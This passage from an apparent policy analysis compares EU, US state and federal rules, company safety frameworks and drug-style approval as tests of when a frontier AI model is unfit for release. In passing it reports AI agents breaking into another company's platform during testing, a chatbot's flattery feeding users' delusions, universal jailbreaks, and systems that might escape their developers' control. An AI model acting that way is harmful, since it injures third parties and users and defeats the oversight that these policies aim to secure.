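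The same announcement includes a rare measurement of how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic gave both the same coding test. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, and Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 55.8 percent, about a twelfth lower. When a filter triggered, an Opus model finished the task, and without that help the gap would probably have been larger. The test consists of difficult programming tasks, which are more likely than most requests to touch on security, and the filters would not reduce performance for someone who uses the model to write letters.

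### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

OpenAI was about to launch three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to stagger the release so the government could test the models' security first. On June 26 it opened a limited preview to about 20 partners. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

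OpenAI complied, but wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It saw the preview as the quickest way to a wider release while the administration worked out the voluntary testing scheme that the president had ordered on June 2. The company expanded the preview worldwide on July 7 and set the general release for July 9, 9to5Mac reports.

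The delay lasted 13 days. People waiting for GPT-5.6 had to use older models, as Anthropic's users did in June, but nobody had yet built anything on it or come to depend on it. A pause before release is therefore much less disruptive than a recall afterward. The benefit of the extra testing is harder to judge, because neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what it found or whether it changed the released version.

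Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its limit voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The limit was formally voluntary, since Commerce had not sent OpenAI an order, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best model off the market. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

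## Laws and company rules for refusing a release

The US government had no published standard for deciding that a model is unfit for release when it took Claude Fable 5 offline and slowed the launch of GPT-5.6. The European Union has one, although developers set most of its details themselves. Legislators in California and New York passed another, but it never took effect. The leading developers have also written their own.

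### The European acceptance test

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the Union. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

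The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, describes one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each.
2. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.
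3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later, or people get around the safeguards.
5. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and in the meantime withholds, restricts, withdraws or recalls the model as necessary.

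This is close to the argument for withholding. But the code counts vetting users and widening access gradually as safeguards, so a developer could try those before withholding the model from everyone.

The developer must also explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the risk would stop being acceptable. For a model like Claude Opus 4, one such condition might be a public universal jailbreak that lasts longer than the developer assumed.

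Each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies could follow the code, assess the same model and reach opposite decisions. The acceptance step also leaves out the model's benefits. The code calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk and encourages methods that preserve useful abilities, but it doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk.

Checking these decisions requires staff, and the experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three European nonprofits complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as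 those about test results.

### The Commission's power to recall a model

The European Commission can overrule a developer's judgement that a model is fit for release. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes removal from the market as the most extreme step available.

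These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers only if the discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The European Commission can also act before a launch. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and it has made at least a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. To examine a model, it can demand the same access as the provider's own employees, including the weights, and can have the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

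This power applies only if the provider appears to have breached a duty, even when the model is dangerous. In practice this requirement may make little difference, because a provider that releases a model whose grave risk it cannot reduce will struggle to show that it has mitigated that risk.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not publicly used any of these powers to restrict a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's platform, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, and it later asked for more detail.

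Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. The Commission's first serious case may therefore depend on what happened inside the laboratories, without settling when a model is unfit for public release.

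### The bar that California and New York dropped

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release such a model or use it for much beyond training and testing if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass deaths from biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

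New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on release. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through such weapons or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban.

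Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by size and cost instead of by use. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Many developers and investors added that nobody could know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. Supporters of open weights feared that developers would be held responsible for whatever strangers did with a published model, and would stop publishing.

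The bill's supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that the leading companies had already promised to test for these dangers. A legal bar on release would hold them to that promise when keeping it became expensive. Regulating how models are used works for a hospital or a bank, which could lose its licence, but does little to stop an attacker who intends to break the law.

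The complaint about vagueness is only partly convincing. American product safety law has long used the phrase "unreasonable risk", and courts apply it, but they usually have data on injuries. The magnet rule failed in court in 2016 because the agency had counted the injuries badly. For a biological attack that has not happened, there would be no injuries to count, so a developer could face a lawsuit over a probability that experts put anywhere from negligible to alarming.

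California and New York both settled for requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's amended RAISE Act follows it closely. Political pressure probably influenced the outcome. The technology industry lobbied hard against both states' proposed bars on release, and President Trump issued an order against state AI laws about a week before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* explains that his later order on frontier models builds on that one.

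A good argument for disclosure is that regulators cannot set a sensible threshold until they know what developers test and find. But a company that honestly reports a grave risk may still release the model.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework that marks which parts come from the EU code and which from SB 53. If a company adopted the EU code's acceptance step in its published framework, California could enforce it. But the company can rewrite its framework, and the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to promise less.

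### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The federal government has no general power to approve models, and the president's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not create one. The order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

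Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. A longer period gives the government more time to repair its own systems before anyone else gets the model. But a developer's lead over its closest rival may be only a few months, and 90 days could use up most of it.

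The order specifies when officials may look at a model, but not what findings would make the model unfit for release. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody cause an epidemic would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking.

The order also did not limit the government's other powers. Its sentence ruling out licensing applies only to the section it appears in, and a later sentence preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. Developers therefore faced a voluntary process backed by an undefined penalty.

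When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all frontier developers. After that experience, the company has an interest in clear rules, and applying them equally would keep less careful rivals from benefiting from Anthropic's caution.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to a November 2026 report in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

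The bill moves the decision from release to development. Release rules cannot prevent harm that happens before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. If a system might escape its developer's control, testing it after it is built is too late.

It is hard to define which systems to ban. Reason argued that the listed traits would make today's AI illegal, and a definition broad enough to cover a dangerous precursor will probably also cover many useful models. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers that month, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their win improves the chances of a hearing, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

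### What would stop a company

With no legal bar to release, the decision in the United States mostly depends on the developer's own policy. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and Anthropic's are in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
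|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | Abilities such as significant help with biological weapons | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level", for example in weapons, hacking or manipulation |
| What would stop a release | A significant risk of catastrophe, if Anthropic also believes it leads the field | Safeguards that do not sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | An inadequate written argument that the risk is under control |
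| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Losing the lead ends the promise to delay | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Keeping to the rules may depend on others adopting similar ones |

OpenAI may lower a requirement if a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's warning about other developers, which dates from an earlier version in February 2025, includes no such conditions.

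Each of the three companies makes the final decision on whether to release a product it wants to sell. OpenAI's board can review its managers' decisions, and Anthropic shares its reasoning with its board and an independent trust, but none of the companies needs an outsider's approval.

The policies also aim at catastrophes, so a company can follow its policy fully and still have no rule for a chatbot that feeds delusions. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o's flattery would not have triggered its policy even if the worst allegations in the lawsuits are true, because the harm came one user at a time and OpenAI did not include flattery among the abilities it tracked.

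### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the required protections in place, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic now promises to delay only if it both considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version also added regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

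Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often fail to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Some of the strongest protections, such as defending model weights against a determined government, might be impossible for one company without help. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to set common rules, but they had been slow to do so.

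Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change showed that safety methods were falling behind the models' abilities. He liked the emphasis on open reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision.

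Kaplan's argument is strongest when a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, because withholding another one then prevents little misuse. It is weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use the model. It is weaker still as a general rule, because if every developer waits for the others, none of them stops, even if all would prefer a joint pause. A unilateral promise cannot solve that problem, but a conditional one could help. Anthropic could have promised to pause if its main competitors did, which would have given them a reason to make the same promise.

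Events since then partly support both sides. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public although its policy did not require it to, so a weaker rule did not stop it from being careful. But nobody outside the company could have required it to do so.

### If models needed approval like drugs

Drug makers face a much heavier burden. Since 1962, American law has required them to give the Food and Drug Administration substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a new drug works for its stated use, as well as evidence that it is safe. The drug cannot be sold unless the agency has this evidence and finds that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it.

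An AI developer in the same position would have to measure benefits as carefully as harms. That would suit a product like GPT-4o, because OpenAI could have compared versions in a randomised trial with willing users. Such a trial might have greatly changed the cases in the California courts.

Drug approval is a poor model for handling rare catastrophes. If none of the 3,000 people who take a drug in trials has a particular injury, statisticians' "rule of three" puts the highest plausible rate of that injury, at 95 percent confidence, at about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. Regulators accept this because they can watch for rarer injuries after approval and withdraw the drug. An AI developer cannot wait for an engineered epidemic to correct its estimate, and weeks of testing without a catastrophe could not rule out a yearly chance of one in 1,000.

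A drug also has a stated use, while a general-purpose model has thousands. An agency could approve a model for coding but not for biology, but to enforce that limit it would depend on the same filters that make Fable 5 hard for biologists to use.

Requiring approval also causes deaths when it delays a good product. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and harmed patients more than it helped them. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law passed. Delay would matter more for AI models in one respect, because a model that spent several years in trials would be obsolete before anyone could buy it.

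### One model under nine tests

A hypothetical model would save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Each year there is also a one in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. No filter, vetting scheme or gradual release reduces that chance without removing the benefit, and no rival has a similar model. These figures are invented, and real developers would not know the equivalent figures for their own models.

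| Test | Would it stop the release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably | The developer must find the risk acceptable, and no safeguard can lower it |
| SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act | Unclear | A court might count the benefit when deciding what is "unreasonable" |
| SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act | No | The developer must disclose its assessment and follow its own framework |
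| Executive order of June 2 | No | It is voluntary and concerns hacking |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably | It would pause advanced development whatever the benefit |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | No safeguard is sufficient |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Probably | The developer could not argue that the risk is under control |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, while it leads | The promise to delay applies only to a leader |
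| Drug-style approval | No, if the maker could prove the figures | Benefits exceed risks on average |

On average the epidemic would kill 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 people a year, a fifth of the number the model saves. The release would therefore pass a test that only compares averages, and would keep passing until the yearly chance of an epidemic reached one in 200. At that level, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is about 5 percent. Many people would refuse that gamble even though the average deaths would equal the lives saved, especially because those who died would not have chosen it.

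A fixed ceiling on risk has the opposite fault of ignoring benefits, so it would stop this model whether it saved 5,000 lives a year or 500,000. The European code does not fully avoid either problem, because a developer can consider benefits when setting its risk tiers without saying so. If developers had to state which benefits they are counting and who would bear the risk, the AI Office could at least challenge the comparison.

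Uncertainty changes the results more than the choice of formula does. If the developer could only put the yearly chance of the epidemic between one in a million and one in 50, the average number of deaths a year could be anywhere from one to 20,000. An agency that requires the seller to prove safety would then refuse the model, while one that has to prove danger itself would probably have to allow it. If a rival released its model, Anthropic's promise to delay would lapse once it no longer led, and OpenAI could consider lowering its requirements, even though the epidemic would be just as deadly.
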